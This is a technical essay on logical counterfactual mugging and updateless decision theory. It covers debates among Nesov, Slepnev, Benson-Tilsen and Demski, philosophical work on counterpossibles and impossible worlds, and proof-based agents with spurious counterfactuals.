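The bet that the AI accepts is the straight bet, except that the AI has no chance to compute the digit before answering. Nothing so far requires the AI to be updateless. A causal agent would write the same program, because writing it causes Omega to predict that the program will pay. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* concludes that dumb agents don't want to become smart ones, and that an agent which uses UDT while proving more and more theorems will be inconsistent over time.

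Slepnev found it startling that an agent should keep accepting bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. His argument is less extreme than this sounds, because any AI able to write a program already knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and would never make a bargain that depended on it. One reader objected that such a bargain would never arise under the laws of physics. The reply was that bargains might arise over more complicated facts, involving future versions of the agent who will find those facts just as trivial.

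### Whether one bit is enough

Nesov questioned the claim that the AI has only one bit to choose when it writes the program. The AI can refer to the digit without knowing it, so it could write a program that computes the digit and acts on the result. This is the right way to handle the straight bet. But in these problems the program is asked to give something up on only one parity. Another participant pointed out that being asked therefore already reveals the parity, so the program has no other case to treat differently.

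Nesov accepted this but thought the one bit should be a refusal. Slepnev at first conceded that Nesov's objection defeated his argument, then withdrew the concession.

Nesov's reason for refusing was that an agent learns different things from observations and computations. In UDT, the agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and from an observation it learns only where in the collection it is. If it opens a box and finds it empty, the box is still full in other worlds. But if it works out a mathematical fact, it learns what every working calculator in every world will show. It may even learn that some of the worlds it was considering don't exist.

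Seeing the coin land tails doesn't change the collection of worlds, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950. Learning the digit does change the collection, and the same policy is then worth −$100. Nesov noted that the agent could foresee this from the start, along with the different value it would give the policy if the digit turned out odd. He didn't know how the agent should balance these points of view, but he thought the problem broke UDT's assumptions and that the answer in this case seemed to be not to pay.

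Another reader argued that uncertainty about mathematics and uncertainty about ordinary facts are interchangeable. Suppose an ordinary fact is locked in a safe, and solving a mathematical problem gives you the combination. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the solution. Nesov mostly agreed that mathematical uncertainty resembles uncertainty about what the worlds contain. But he said it doesn't resemble uncertainty about which world one is in, the kind that UDT handles by ignoring observations.

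Nesov had also explained why an agent should ever ignore what it knows. Agents in different possible worlds can coordinate only by using what they all know, so each should ignore whatever the others don't share. The agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails have seen different results, so each should ignore the result it saw. Both parties to Dai's bargain over a universe can compute the millionth digit, so he argued that neither has to ignore it.

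The difficulty is that the counterparts compute different results. In the world where the digit is even, the agent computes "even", and if the impossible world counts at all, the agent there computes "odd". Nesov considered something close to this later in the thread, when he treated the bargain as one among four agents, a possible pair and an impossible pair. All four could decide jointly only by setting aside the digit, which would mean handing over control.

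His distinction explains why an agent that computes the digit changes its view of the policy. Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in the agent's caring measure, the weights it gives to possible worlds when trading a loss in one for a gain in another. But the AI in Slepnev's argument writes its program while it still gives weight to both parities. It can foresee that a program free to reconsider would refuse, so it has good reason to write one that won't reconsider.

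Nesov doubted that binding oneself early achieves anything if one can make the same decision later. He could think of two exceptions. The agent might have less computing power later, or it might need to show its commitment to others who couldn't follow its later reasoning. The mugging adds a third, because the agent will have more computing power later and will use it to decide not to pay.

### Betting on mathematics

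The AI also has to be willing to bet on a digit it can't compute. Slepnev granted that his argument might only show that it is odd to represent uncertainty about mathematics with probabilities, and assigning a probability of 1/2 to "even" is incoherent. A reader answered that 1/2 is consistent with what the AI knows at the time, just as an early physicist didn't violate the rules of probability by being confident in Newtonian mechanics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one parity of the digit contradicts the AI's own axioms, while Newtonian mechanics didn't contradict anything the physicist already accepted.

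But the argument requires only an AI that will accept this one bet, not a coherent set of probabilities, and any weight on "odd" above 1/101 is enough for that. Someone who thinks that uncomputed digits have no probabilities at all can avoid Slepnev's conclusion, but they also have no reason to accept the straight bet. That seems a serious drawback, since the bet pays 100 to 1 on what looks like an even chance.

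The difference from ordinary probability matters more once the agent has computed the digit and has to decide whether its new beliefs should replace the old ones. With a physical coin, the new beliefs are the old ones conditioned on evidence, which is a good reason to trust them. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, another 2016 post, raises the problem that when an agent's beliefs about mathematics improve, the revision may not be a Bayesian update. Its author had expected a series of steadily more consistent probability distributions to solve logical uncertainty, and still thought it the most promising approach, but became convinced by thinking about bets on logical coins that some problems also need a logically updateless decision theory.

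### Agents that know different amounts

In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev restated the puzzle with a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit and a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1. The stupid agent should pay and the smart one should refuse, but if a stupid agent were asked to write a smart one, it would write one that pays.

Slepnev's argument applies only to a smart agent that used to be ignorant of the digit, or whose creator was. A smart agent that knew the digit from the start should refuse. If the smart and ignorant agents are unrelated, there is no conflict between them, because each acts correctly on what it knows.

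It follows that two agents with the same knowledge and computing power can rightly act differently, because one of them was written by someone who couldn't compute the digit. Anyone who thinks a decision should depend only on what the agent now knows will find this hard to accept, but empirical updatelessness has the same consequence. Two agents who have both seen tails can act differently because they started with different priors. Slepnev accepted the consequence and described the logical prior as something an agent inherits from its creators.

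This leaves open the date at which the prior should be fixed. A reader of Slepnev's 2012 post thought any date would be arbitrary, and imagined two UDT agents that fail to coordinate only because they fixed their priors at different times. Someone replied that preferences fixed at a given date are already consistent over time. This is correct, but it holds for every date, so it doesn't help an agent choose one.

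### Which program to write and which theory to follow

A comment on Slepnev's post separates two questions that the argument conflates. If decision theory is meant to answer "what kind of AI should I write?", giving the AI a logical prior is very likely correct. The comment adds that Dai was asking "what decision theory should I be following?", which seems much harder.

A programmer who can't compute the digit can make the program pay, but a person who has already computed it, and whom nobody programmed, needs a reason to hand over $100 now. The fact that they would once have written a program to pay is a reason only if they accept Slepnev's starting principle, that one should do what one would have precommitted to doing. A reader of Nesov's 2009 post tried to supply a reason, arguing that before the mugging you would have wanted to bind your future self to pay, even without warning that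 self, and that the only way to do this is to be someone who pays now. This states the principle well but doesn't give an independent reason to accept it.

Garrabrant gave a reason to pay that applies at the moment of decision, which *Naturalistic Logical Updates* reports from memory. You can't tell whether you are the real agent or a simulation that Omega has fooled about the digit, and Omega might have tampered with your reasoning. The real agent would like to keep the $100, and the simulated one would like to give it up so that the real one gets $10,000. Garrabrant recommended following a policy you would have endorsed beforehand instead of trying to work out how likely you are to be the simulation. The argument depends on how Omega makes its prediction, as the post notes. Like Dai's suggestion about edited copies, it works by making the agent unsure of the digit.

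There is no general proof that it is always best to do what one would have precommitted to. When a reader asked for one, another replied that the universe might punish an agent for adding a precommitment stage. Someone else thought the principle was obviously good but hard to state precisely, and gave problems in which the agent knows more than Omega as plausible exceptions.

Sophisticated choice is a well-known alternative in the philosophy of choice over time. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and plans around that. In the mugging, it predicts that it will refuse, so it never plans to pay and never abandons a plan. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* pointed out that this agent is dynamically consistent in the standard sense, even though it doesn't pay. Dynamic consistency alone therefore doesn't establish Slepnev's conclusion.

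Dai replied that such an agent still lacks reflective stability, which he called "self-endorsement". The post's author added that by "dynamically stable" he had meant a theory that never needs commitments, so it always acts as it would if it could bind itself in advance. The commenter thought this begged the question, and asked why instability in that sense was a fault.

The answer depends on what one wants from a decision theory. Someone designing an AI that can modify itself has a practical reason to care, because an unstable design may not last. But a person who only wants to know what is rational after computing the digit can accept that their earlier self would have written a program that pays, and still refuse to pay.

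Another commenter on the same post suggested that an agent should be updateless about observations but update on its own computations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still cooperates in the more common problems involving predictors. If it foresees a mugging over a digit, it can build another agent to pay on its behalf. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose some value in muggings it didn't foresee, and preferred this to what they called the mess of being updateless about logic.

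The post's author objected that there is no sharp line between computing and observing, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The commenter answered that the line is clear enough for an agent with a prior over universes and a channel through which its observations arrive. The author also objected that the agent has to decide on its commitments before it has thought much about anything, so it may choose them badly. This is a real problem, but a logically updateless agent also judges everything by a prior it settled on before doing much thinking.

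The two also disagreed about how much the loss would matter. The author expected muggings over digits to be rare but thought that similar situations would come up when agents bargain. The commenter asked for an example in which logical updatelessness would help, because it seemed that it could plausibly lead to terrible decisions in the post's bargaining cases.

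## Whether it makes sense to care about mathematically impossible worlds

A logically updateless agent that has learned that the digit is even still pays $100 for the sake of a world in which the digit is odd, though no such world could have existed. Someone may find this absurd even if they agree that a good agent does whatever it would have precommitted to doing. How absurd it is depends partly on what the weights in the agent's prior mean.

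### Priors as degrees of caring

An updateless agent scoring a policy uses the probability of a world only to multiply the utility it gets there. Suppose Ann gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each and values a dollar equally in both cases. Bob gives heads a probability of only 1/4, but cares three times as much about a dollar on heads as about a dollar on tails. His weight on a dollar is 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 on heads and 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 on tails. Since Bob weighs the two cases equally, as Ann does, they rank every policy in the same order, and nobody could tell from their choices that their beliefs differ.

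This is why some decision theorists interpret an updateless agent's prior as a caring measure. On this reading, assigning probability 1/2 to an odd digit means the agent cares equally about worlds where the digit is odd and worlds where it is even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a logical prior as containing its creator's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring".

Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent can care only about the real world, because its observations always fit many possible worlds, and it has to weigh its influence on some of them against its influence on others. The weights usually come from a preference for simple worlds, and the evidence alone doesn't determine them.

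In one forum discussion, a participant said they did not care about any mathematical structure other than the world they were in. Another replied with the argument from precommitment but admitted that a mathematical coin was trickier than a physical one.

If a prior is a caring measure, learning a fact changes what the agent cares about. An agent that starts with equal weights on even and odd, then computes "even" and updates, no longer values any amount of money in the odd case. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a change of utility function, which gives the earlier agent a reason to bind the later one.

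He finds this puzzling because an agent has to learn mathematical facts, and learning them seems to alter its concerns, which we naturally think of as fixed. He wonders whether the problem is expected utility itself, so that an agent shouldn't be maximising an approximation to what it really cares about.

Nesov suggested that working out a mathematical fact can instead be described as resolving the agent's uncertainty about its own utility function. On this view, the agent always cared only about worlds that obey the true arithmetic, and 1/2 was its estimate of how much the odd case counted. Refusing to pay then looks like correcting an error rather than betraying an earlier self. But the earlier self has only the estimate to go on, so the conflict remains.

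### The case against

The axioms of arithmetic, together with the false claim that the 10,000th digit of pi is odd, prove every statement, including contradictory ones about what Omega pays. To score policies, the agent needs a definite utility in every world that has any weight, but no number is the right utility for a world where the axioms hold and the digit is odd.

Perhaps one can keep the odd digit and drop whatever contradicts it, but it is hard to say what should go. The philosopher Hartry Field, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009), thought that nothing sensible could be said about how things would differ if there were no number 17, because the supposition doesn't specify what mathematics should replace ours. He contrasted this with the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. If it were false, some infinite sets could not be compared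 in size and certain well-known theorems would fail.

The suppositions that 1 is even and that the 10,000th digit is odd both look more like the missing number 17. Neither specifies which step of the usual calculation goes differently, or whether another method of computing the digit would agree. One participant in a discussion of the mugging wondered whether trying a second method in that world might "blow up the calculator". Nisan's *Counterfactuals thick and thin* makes the same contrast with physical events. We can use a causal model to work out what would have happened if someone had called a coin toss differently, but we have nothing like it for mathematics.

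A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* called it a type error to care about mathematical statements, because statements belong to the agent's map and an agent should care about the territory. On this view, an agent might come to care about abstract structures as well as the physical world, and might use statements to pick those structures out, but it would still care about the structures themselves. This is a serious objection in the case of the digit, because every structure that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic has the same 10,000th digit of pi, so no structure fits the description "arithmetic, but with an odd digit there."

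An agent with such a prior seems to make bargains that benefit nobody, since it gives up a real $100 and the person who would have received the $10,000 could not have existed. But nobody receives the $10,000 in the mugging with a deterministic coin either. Someone who refuses to pay in both cases is consistent. Someone who pays in the coin case and refuses in the digit case needs a reason to care about a possible world that didn't happen but not about an impossible one. The best reason available is that the merely possible world has definite contents, which brings back the problem of saying what an impossible world contains.

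### What philosophers make of impossible suppositions

Philosophers have argued about the same problem through counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something impossible were true. On the standard theory of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the condition holds trivially. Vacuists accept the result that every counterpossible is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. On the vacuist view, it is true both that mathematicians would have been amazed if he had done it and that they would not have been.

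For an agent that has computed an even digit, vacuism removes the usual reason to pay. It makes "if the digit had been odd, Omega would have rewarded me for being willing to pay" true, but it also makes "if the digit had been odd, Omega would have given me nothing" true.

Timothy Williamson is the leading defender of vacuism, the orthodox view that counterfactuals with impossible antecedents (counterpossibles) are all true. *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* starts from two claims: if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different, and if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is. These seem incompatible, but whales presumably could not have been fish, so vacuism makes both true. *Counterpossibles* (2018) attributes the impression that some counterpossibles are false to a fallible rule of thumb that people use to judge such sentences. It also compares counterpossibles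 with generalisations that are true because nothing falls under them. In an empty room, for example, "everyone here is asleep" and "everyone here is awake" are both true.

Williamson's main argument against non-vacuism, the view that some counterpossibles are false, uses arithmetic. *Williamson on counterpossibles* describes his example of someone who answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7 but mistakenly believes he answered "13". A non-vacuist wants to say that if 5 + 7 were 13, this person would still have got the sum wrong. Williamson replies that such judgements cannot be defended once we think them through. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, 5 + 5 would be 11, and so on down to 0 = 1, so someone who gave no answers to a question would have given one.

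Assuming a false digit of pi also leads to a contradiction, and the proof is short once one knows the true digit. The 10,000th digit is 8. If it were 7 and the other digits were the same, pi would equal pi − 10^(−10,000), so 10^(−10,000) would be 0. Multiplying both sides by 10^10,000 gives 1 = 0.

The philosophers Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno answered Williamson by distinguishing two ways of taking his conclusion. If we go on supposing the false arithmetic, all that follows is that if 0 were 1 and someone had given no right answers, they would have given one, which seems true and harmless. If we stop supposing it, the strange conclusion no longer follows. *Against Vacuism* argues that people set aside background assumptions that conflict with an ordinary false supposition, and that vacuism results from failing to do the same with an impossible one. For the mugging, this means setting aside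 the calculation that gave 8 and keeping everything one knows about Omega.

Non-vacuists such as Daniel Nolan add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Nolan holds that for anything impossible, some impossible world represents it as true. So there is a world where the digit is odd and Omega pays. But on the most permissive view of impossible worlds, there is also one where the digit is odd and Omega doesn't pay, and one where the digit is odd and Omega does both. Whether Omega would have paid then depends on which of these worlds is most like ours. Nolan proposed that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, though he and others also offered apparent counterexamples. For instance, a world like ours except for a single T-shirt that is both white and black all over seems closer than one where the laws of physics are upside down. Neither the proposal nor the counterexamples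 rank the impossible worlds in which the digit is odd, and the agent needs that ranking for its calculation.

Non-vacuism therefore allows the agent's reason for paying to be good, but it doesn't establish what Omega would do. Vacuism doesn't show that the agent shouldn't pay, either. An agent that hasn't computed the digit can reason from "if it turns out to be odd" without supposing anything it knows to be false. And if Omega lies to the agent or edits its program, Omega's prediction depends on what an actual program does.

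### Giving impossible worlds definite contents

If a world is a description, such as a list of sentences, a contradiction on the list does not make anything in reality contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as an answer to the worry that inconsistencies in impossible worlds would make our own world inconsistent. The list for an odd digit can include "Omega pays $10,000" and leave out "Omega pays nothing", so the utility is well defined. But if the list obeys no logic, there is no guidance on which sentences belong on it.

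One compromise is to keep the logic and admit only theories that have no short refutation. Mark Jago proposed something similar for human belief. On his view, a rational but limited person may leave it open that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but nobody can leave it open that 0 is 1. One worry about this view is that proof length is a poor guide to how obvious a conclusion is. Some of the logical priors that decision theorists have proposed also allow inconsistent theories whose contradictions take a long time to find.

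This explains how a sensible agent can give weight 1/2 to a digit being odd before computing it, but it doesn't show that the agent should keep that weight afterwards. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper model a reasoner who rules out impossible worlds as a chain of deduction shows they are impossible. This describes learning mathematics well, but a logically updateless agent must not rule out worlds this way when choosing a policy.

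Benson-Tilsen's alternative does not require complete worlds. Instead of a single prior, the agent has a rule that takes a short list of computations with assumed results and returns a best guess about everything else. If the assumed result is that a program for the 10,000th digit outputs 7, the rule might return that Omega pays and that the sun rises as usual, without describing a whole arithmetic in which the digit is 7. The rule is equivalent to a fixed prior if its guesses for different lists fit together in the right way. They do not have to, so the rule can also represent the kind of supposition used in causal reasoning. Nesov's surgery on the agent's program does something similar.

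This answers Field's complaint by requiring the rule to specify the consequences, although somebody still has to choose the rule. If the rule fixes the output of one program but not of another program for the same digit, the agent can run the second program and get 8. If the rule fixes both, it needs a way to recognise programs that compute the same thing. Benson-Tilsen allows that the right answers may be partly subjective, as probabilities and utilities are, in which case they can't be derived from mathematics alone.

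### L-zombies

Another reply is that an agent can't dismiss its counterparts by appealing to its own reality. The argument uses the l-zombie, or "logical philosophical zombie", a person who could have existed but doesn't. A program would compute that person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anybody ran it, but nobody ever does.

Anyone who concludes from their own experience that they exist is reasoning as their l-zombie counterparts would. Usually this is harmless, because the l-zombies, who would be wrong, affect nothing, and anyone who actually reasons this way is right. The l-zombies' mistake can matter when a predictor acts on what they would do.

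Suppose Omega tosses a coin with a 1/1,000 chance of heads. On heads, it lets you choose whether it creates a benevolent AI or destroys humanity. On tails, it creates the AI if it predicted that you would have chosen destruction on heads, and destroys humanity if it predicted that you would have chosen the AI. A policy of choosing destruction saves humanity with probability 0.999, compared with 0.001 for a policy of choosing the AI. You then see heads. Choosing the AI now looks obviously right, but if the coin had landed tails, the version of you that sees heads would be an l-zombie that reasons just as you do and whose answer decides humanity's fate.

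The l-zombie argument adds to the case for precommitment because it applies even if you never had a chance to precommit. Suppose Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple on tails. You have always known that the star isn't purple, so precommitting would never have looked worthwhile to you, but the argument still supports destruction.

Critics disagreed about whether a program that nobody runs has an output. One participant argued that it does, just as pi has a googolth digit whether or not anyone calculates it. Another replied that there is only the output the program would produce if someone ran it. The second description seems to be enough for Omega's purposes.

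The argument is harder to apply to a digit of pi. With the coin, the same program can receive either "heads" or "tails" as input. The digit isn't an input, because the program computes it, and every correct run gives 8. If impossible agents count at all, then an agent in an odd-digit world might also believe that it had checked its arithmetic and found its world consistent, so the real agent's confidence would be no evidence that it is the real one. A sceptic can answer that an l-zombie is a program someone could run, whereas no one could run a working program that computes the wrong digit.

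### One digit among many

One can also avoid impossible worlds by treating the digit as one of many. Suppose Omega plays the game with 1,000 successive digits of pi, about half of them odd. An agent that pays on every even digit loses about $50,000 and gains about $5 million, all in the actual world. It has an ordinary reason to pay on the even digits, because Omega's predictions on the odd digits depend on the same rule.

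This works only if there are other games. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* was asked to imagine caring about a single world whose program has Omega using the millionth digit, with no others to average over. The commenter asked where that program came from. If another Omega wrote it, the choice of digit is suspect, and if it is the laws of physics, the digit can be treated as ordinary chance. Another participant would cooperate if the problem couldn't be separated from its other instances, but otherwise had "nothing meaningful to say".

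### Easy sums, hard sums and impossible ones

These positions differ most clearly when the mathematical fact varies in difficulty. The table assumes that Omega knows the answer, plays honestly, and edits the agent's program to find out what the agent would have done if the other answer were true. It also assumes that the agent doesn't take this editing into account.

| How the agent treats refuted worlds | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10,000th digit of pi, after computing it | A digit that only Omega could compute |
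|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them as soon as it refutes them | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Keeps the weights of a prior with basic arithmetic built in | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Counts only other real games of the same kind | Refuses | Pays if there are enough of them | Pays |

A prior with simple arithmetic built in gives no weight to Slepnev's worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, but it can still give weight to different values of the 10,000th digit of pi. An ordinary computer finds that digit almost at once, but someone without a computer can't, and an agent may have been in that position when it chose its policy.

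Rejecting impossible worlds altogether is hard to reconcile with betting on a digit that only Omega could ever compute. One of the digit's two possible parities is as contradictory as 2 + 2 = 5, yet anyone who accepts the straight bet gives weight to both. In this sense, an agent with limited computing power can't avoid caring about some impossible worlds. The objections about contradictions show at most that it should stop caring about such a world once it has refuted it.

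Even that rule has an awkward consequence. An agent that ignores observations when choosing a policy but updates on its own computations will pay if it reads the digit off a calculator, because the reading is an observation, but refuse if it computes the digit in its head.

The agent could also discount refuted worlds without ignoring them. If it keeps a fraction k of its original concern for the odd case, it pays when 10,000k is greater than 100, so k must be above 1 percent. If the prize were $101, k would have to be above 99 percent. An agent with k between these values would pay in the usual problem, but its earlier self would still want to commit it to paying when the prize was small.

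### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* begins with a case where caring about other worlds leads to a bad outcome. People are about to switch on a very capable AI, and they think it equally likely that they value puppies or rainbows. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The AI will find out which they value within seconds.

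If each hypothesis about human values counts only what happens in the world where it is true, the best policy is to observe the people and make what they want. But a hypothesis may be a "nosy neighbor" that also counts what happens in the world where it is false. The table gives the expected value of each policy in both cases.

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
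|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value in each world | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, UDT makes rainbows whatever it learns, even if the people clearly want puppies. This can happen even if the puppy hypothesis doesn't include a second universe. Mathematics contains a description of both worlds, or a good enough approximation, and a hypothesis can assign value to what is described. The Game of Life is a simple simulation on a grid, and someone who cares about its patterns wherever mathematics describes them already has values of this kind.

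Demski's solution is to have the hypotheses bargain. The fallback is the policy f_c that an agent would follow if it conditioned on everything it learned. Write EU_h(f) for the expected utility of policy f if hypothesis h is true. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product, over all hypotheses, of

EU_h(f) − EU_h(f_c).

This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal. Here the fallback is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Any change that raises one value lowers the other in proportion, so the bargain raises neither above the fallback. It also rules out always making rainbows, because that would be worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis.

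The chosen policy still maximises expected utility for some prior, but that prior may not match the agent's honest beliefs. One commenter objected that if both hypotheses are indifferent to which universe they are in, the agent should make rainbows because they are cheaper. Demski replied that this is right if the even odds fully represent what people want, but that if the odds express doubt about some true set of values, there is a stronger case for a policy that is better by those values, whatever they turn out to be.

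The rule has technical faults. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, neither can gain without the other losing, so the product is never positive and the agent has no reason to make improvements that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Another commenter noticed that a policy can score high by making two hypotheses worse off, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The rule therefore has to exclude policies that are worse than the fallback for any hypothesis.

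Demski thinks the same method can handle doubt about which prior is correct. In the mugging, one can treat "even" and "odd" as the two hypotheses. The fallback is to refuse, which gains nothing under either hypothesis. A policy of paying gains $10,000 under "odd" but loses $100 under "even", so the agent refuses because paying is worse than the fallback under "even". In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega asks for the money whether the parity is even or odd. A policy of always paying then gains $9,900 under both hypotheses, so the agent pays.

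The result depends on how the agent divides its possibilities into hypotheses. If it puts both parities into a single hypothesis, there is no bargaining between hypotheses, so it maximises ordinary expected utility and pays. Demski has sketched a more general account in which the agent divides its possibilities according to what it is unsure it ought to care about. An agent that wants good results only in the real world can treat the outcome of Omega's coin as one of those uncertainties and decline to pay. An agent that is certain of its values follows ordinary UDT.

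The account assumes that a single agent's decisions should serve a common purpose and not work against each other. Under one test, a policy fails if another policy would be better from the standpoint of every decision the agent faces, each judged by what the agent knows at that point. In the mugging, both paying and refusing pass this test, because paying looks better by $4,950 before the agent computes the digit, and refusing looks better by $100 after it finds an even digit. A stricter test would have to give one standpoint priority or weigh them against each other, and Demski has not worked out the details.

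## Why agents that know all of logic cannot be logically updateless

A logically omniscient agent's prior already settles the parity of every digit of pi, so the agent is not uncertain about the digit even before it updates. In the most exact models of updateless agents, the agents are logically omniscient or nearly so, and they refuse to pay in Nesov's problem.

### A prior with no ignorance in it

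Take an agent whose prior P is coherent and gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. The 10,000th digit of pi is 8.

1. A finite calculation proves that the digit is even, so P(even) = 1 and P(odd) = 0.
2. A policy of paying is worth 10,000 × P(odd) − 100 × P(even) = −$100, and a policy of refusing is worth $0.
3. The agent therefore prefers to refuse before it has observed or calculated anything.

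The agent can't recover the missing case by conditioning on the digit being odd, because the probability of any statement X would then be P(X and odd) / P(odd), which is 0/0.

Being updateless doesn't help an agent that knows all of logic, because learning the digit doesn't change the weights it gives to worlds. If c is the result of a correct calculation, P₀(w | c) = P₀(w) for every world w. The agent gets the same answer whether or not it conditions on c, so empirical and logical updatelessness are the same for it.

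Like any agent that has always known the digit, the agent loses nothing by its own estimate. But a programmer who doesn't know the digit and gives each parity even odds loses an expected $4,950 by building a program with a coherent prior, if Omega makes its prediction by editing the program.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suspected that existing models of decision theory implicitly assume omniscience, and said the solution was to model an agent with bounded computing power. The reply was that the problem is trickier, because it calls for an agent with unlimited computing power that temporarily adopts the preferences of a bounded one.

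### Agents that search for proofs

Some models of UDT use no probabilities. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a world program that calls an agent program and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if my output is a, the utility is u", and takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility. The proofs use a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA).

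His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and $1 million in a second box only if it predicted that the agent would take just the second. The agent can prove that taking just the second box yields $1 million and that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes just the second.

As long as the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, the theorem the agent acts on is true. The agent never takes both boxes, so the premise "my output is 'both'" is false, and a false premise implies everything, including that taking both yields a billion dollars. But the agent cannot find a proof that taking both yields a billion dollars. If it did, it would take both boxes and receive $1,000, and the axioms would have proved something false.

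### The mugging as a program

Slepnev doesn't apply this agent to the mugging with a digit. The working below is a derivation from his definitions and not a published result. The mugging becomes this program:

```
def U():
    if Is_Even(Pi(10000)):
        return -100 if A() == "pay" else 0
    else:
        return 10000 if A() == "pay" else 0
```

`A()` is the agent's answer when Omega says that the digit is even and asks for $100. It appears in both branches because Omega's payment when the digit is odd depends on the same answer.

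The statement "If I refuse, the utility is 0" has a short proof, because refusing yields 0 in both branches. The utility of paying depends on the digit. If the maximum proof length is large enough to cover the calculation of the digit, the agent proves that paying yields −$100, and it refuses.

If the maximum is too small, the agent can prove only that paying yields either −$100 or $10,000. It finds no definite utility for paying, so it acts on the only utility it has found, the 0 for refusing, and refuses again. This agent resembles the ignorant agent that ought to pay, but the algorithm has no step that turns "either −$100 or $10,000" into an expected value of $4,950.

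The agent refuses to pay whenever its maximum proof length exceeds the length of the short proof. Once it has found that proof, the highest utility it has proved is at least 0. It would then pay only if it had proved that paying yields at least 0, which is false because the digit is even and paying costs $100.

A reader of one of Slepnev's later posts suggested counting an action as worth 0 if the agent can't prove its utility. In the mugging, this would produce a tie. Slepnev agreed that the rule would work but was reluctant to call the agent optimal. A designer could replace the 0 with $4,950, but that figure would come from a prior over the digit, not a proof.

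When the digit is odd, as the 10,001st is, the same agent refuses to pay and misses $10,000 if its maximum is small. If its maximum is large, it proves that paying yields $10,000, and pays. An agent with a large maximum therefore pays only when the digit is odd, which is the best policy against an Omega that lies to an unedited copy.

If Omega edits the agent, the second branch has to call an altered program, and it is unclear how to alter a theorem prover. Suppose Omega adds the false axiom that the 10,001st digit is even. The axioms are then inconsistent, and a long enough search will find proofs of every utility for every action, so the altered agent's choice depends on which proofs it happens to find first. The agent still refuses on the 10,000th digit, because the second branch never runs there.

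The agent could instead return a policy f that specifies its answer if told "even" and its answer if told "odd". There are four such policies, and the utility depends only on the answer for "even". With a large maximum, the agent proves that the two policies with "pay" as that answer yield −$100 and that the other two yield 0, so it still refuses.

**Drawing the position at random.** In Nesov's random-position variant, let Omega draw either the 10,000th or the 10,001st digit with equal chance. Since the agent doesn't use probabilities, the program has to average over the two draws. Here `A(10000)` is the agent's answer when Omega asks about the 10,000th digit:

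```
def U():
    total = 0
    for n in (10000, 10001):
        if Is_Even(Pi(n)):
            total += -100 if A(10000) == "pay" else 0
        else:
            total += 10000 if A(10000) == "pay" else 0
    return total / 2
```

An agent that can determine both digits proves that paying yields (−100 + 10,000) / 2 = $4,950, so it pays. An agent that can't determine them finds no definite utility for paying, so it refuses. More computing power helps here because both draws appear in the program.

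| Version of the mugging | Maximum proof length too small to settle the digits | Large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000th digit, one answer | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10,000th digit, whole policy | Refuses | Refuses |
| Position drawn at random | Refuses | Pays |

### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

These results rely on the agent examining every proof up to its length limit. An agent that stops at the first utility it can prove for each action may choose the worse action even in a trivial problem. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how such an agent can end up with 5 when one action gives 5 and the other gives 10.

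The derivation uses Löb's theorem. If PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA also proves φ. Let φ be "the agent takes the 5".

1. Suppose φ is provable. Then it is provable that the agent doesn't take the 10.
2. A false premise implies anything, so it is provable that taking the 10 yields 0.
3. If the agent's search reaches that proof before the proof that taking the 10 yields 10, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
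4. So if φ is provable, φ is true. PA can prove this much, and by Löb's theorem it then proves φ.

The agent takes the 5. The statement that taking the 10 yields 0 is a spurious counterfactual, which is true only because the agent never takes the 10. Step 3 requires the agent to know the order in which it searches. Without a condition like this, the same reasoning would also show that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

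A badly ordered search can even make an agent pay Omega. Suppose the list of possible utilities includes a $1,000 fine that Omega never imposes. For refusing, the agent first checks whether the utility is −$1,000, and for paying, it first checks some higher figure. If PA proved that the agent doesn't refuse, the agent would find the spurious proof that refusing yields −$1,000, compare that with a higher figure for paying, and pay. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent doesn't refuse, so the agent pays. But it would also pay a stranger who asked for $100 and offered no prize on any digit, so its payment to Omega has nothing to do with logical updatelessness.

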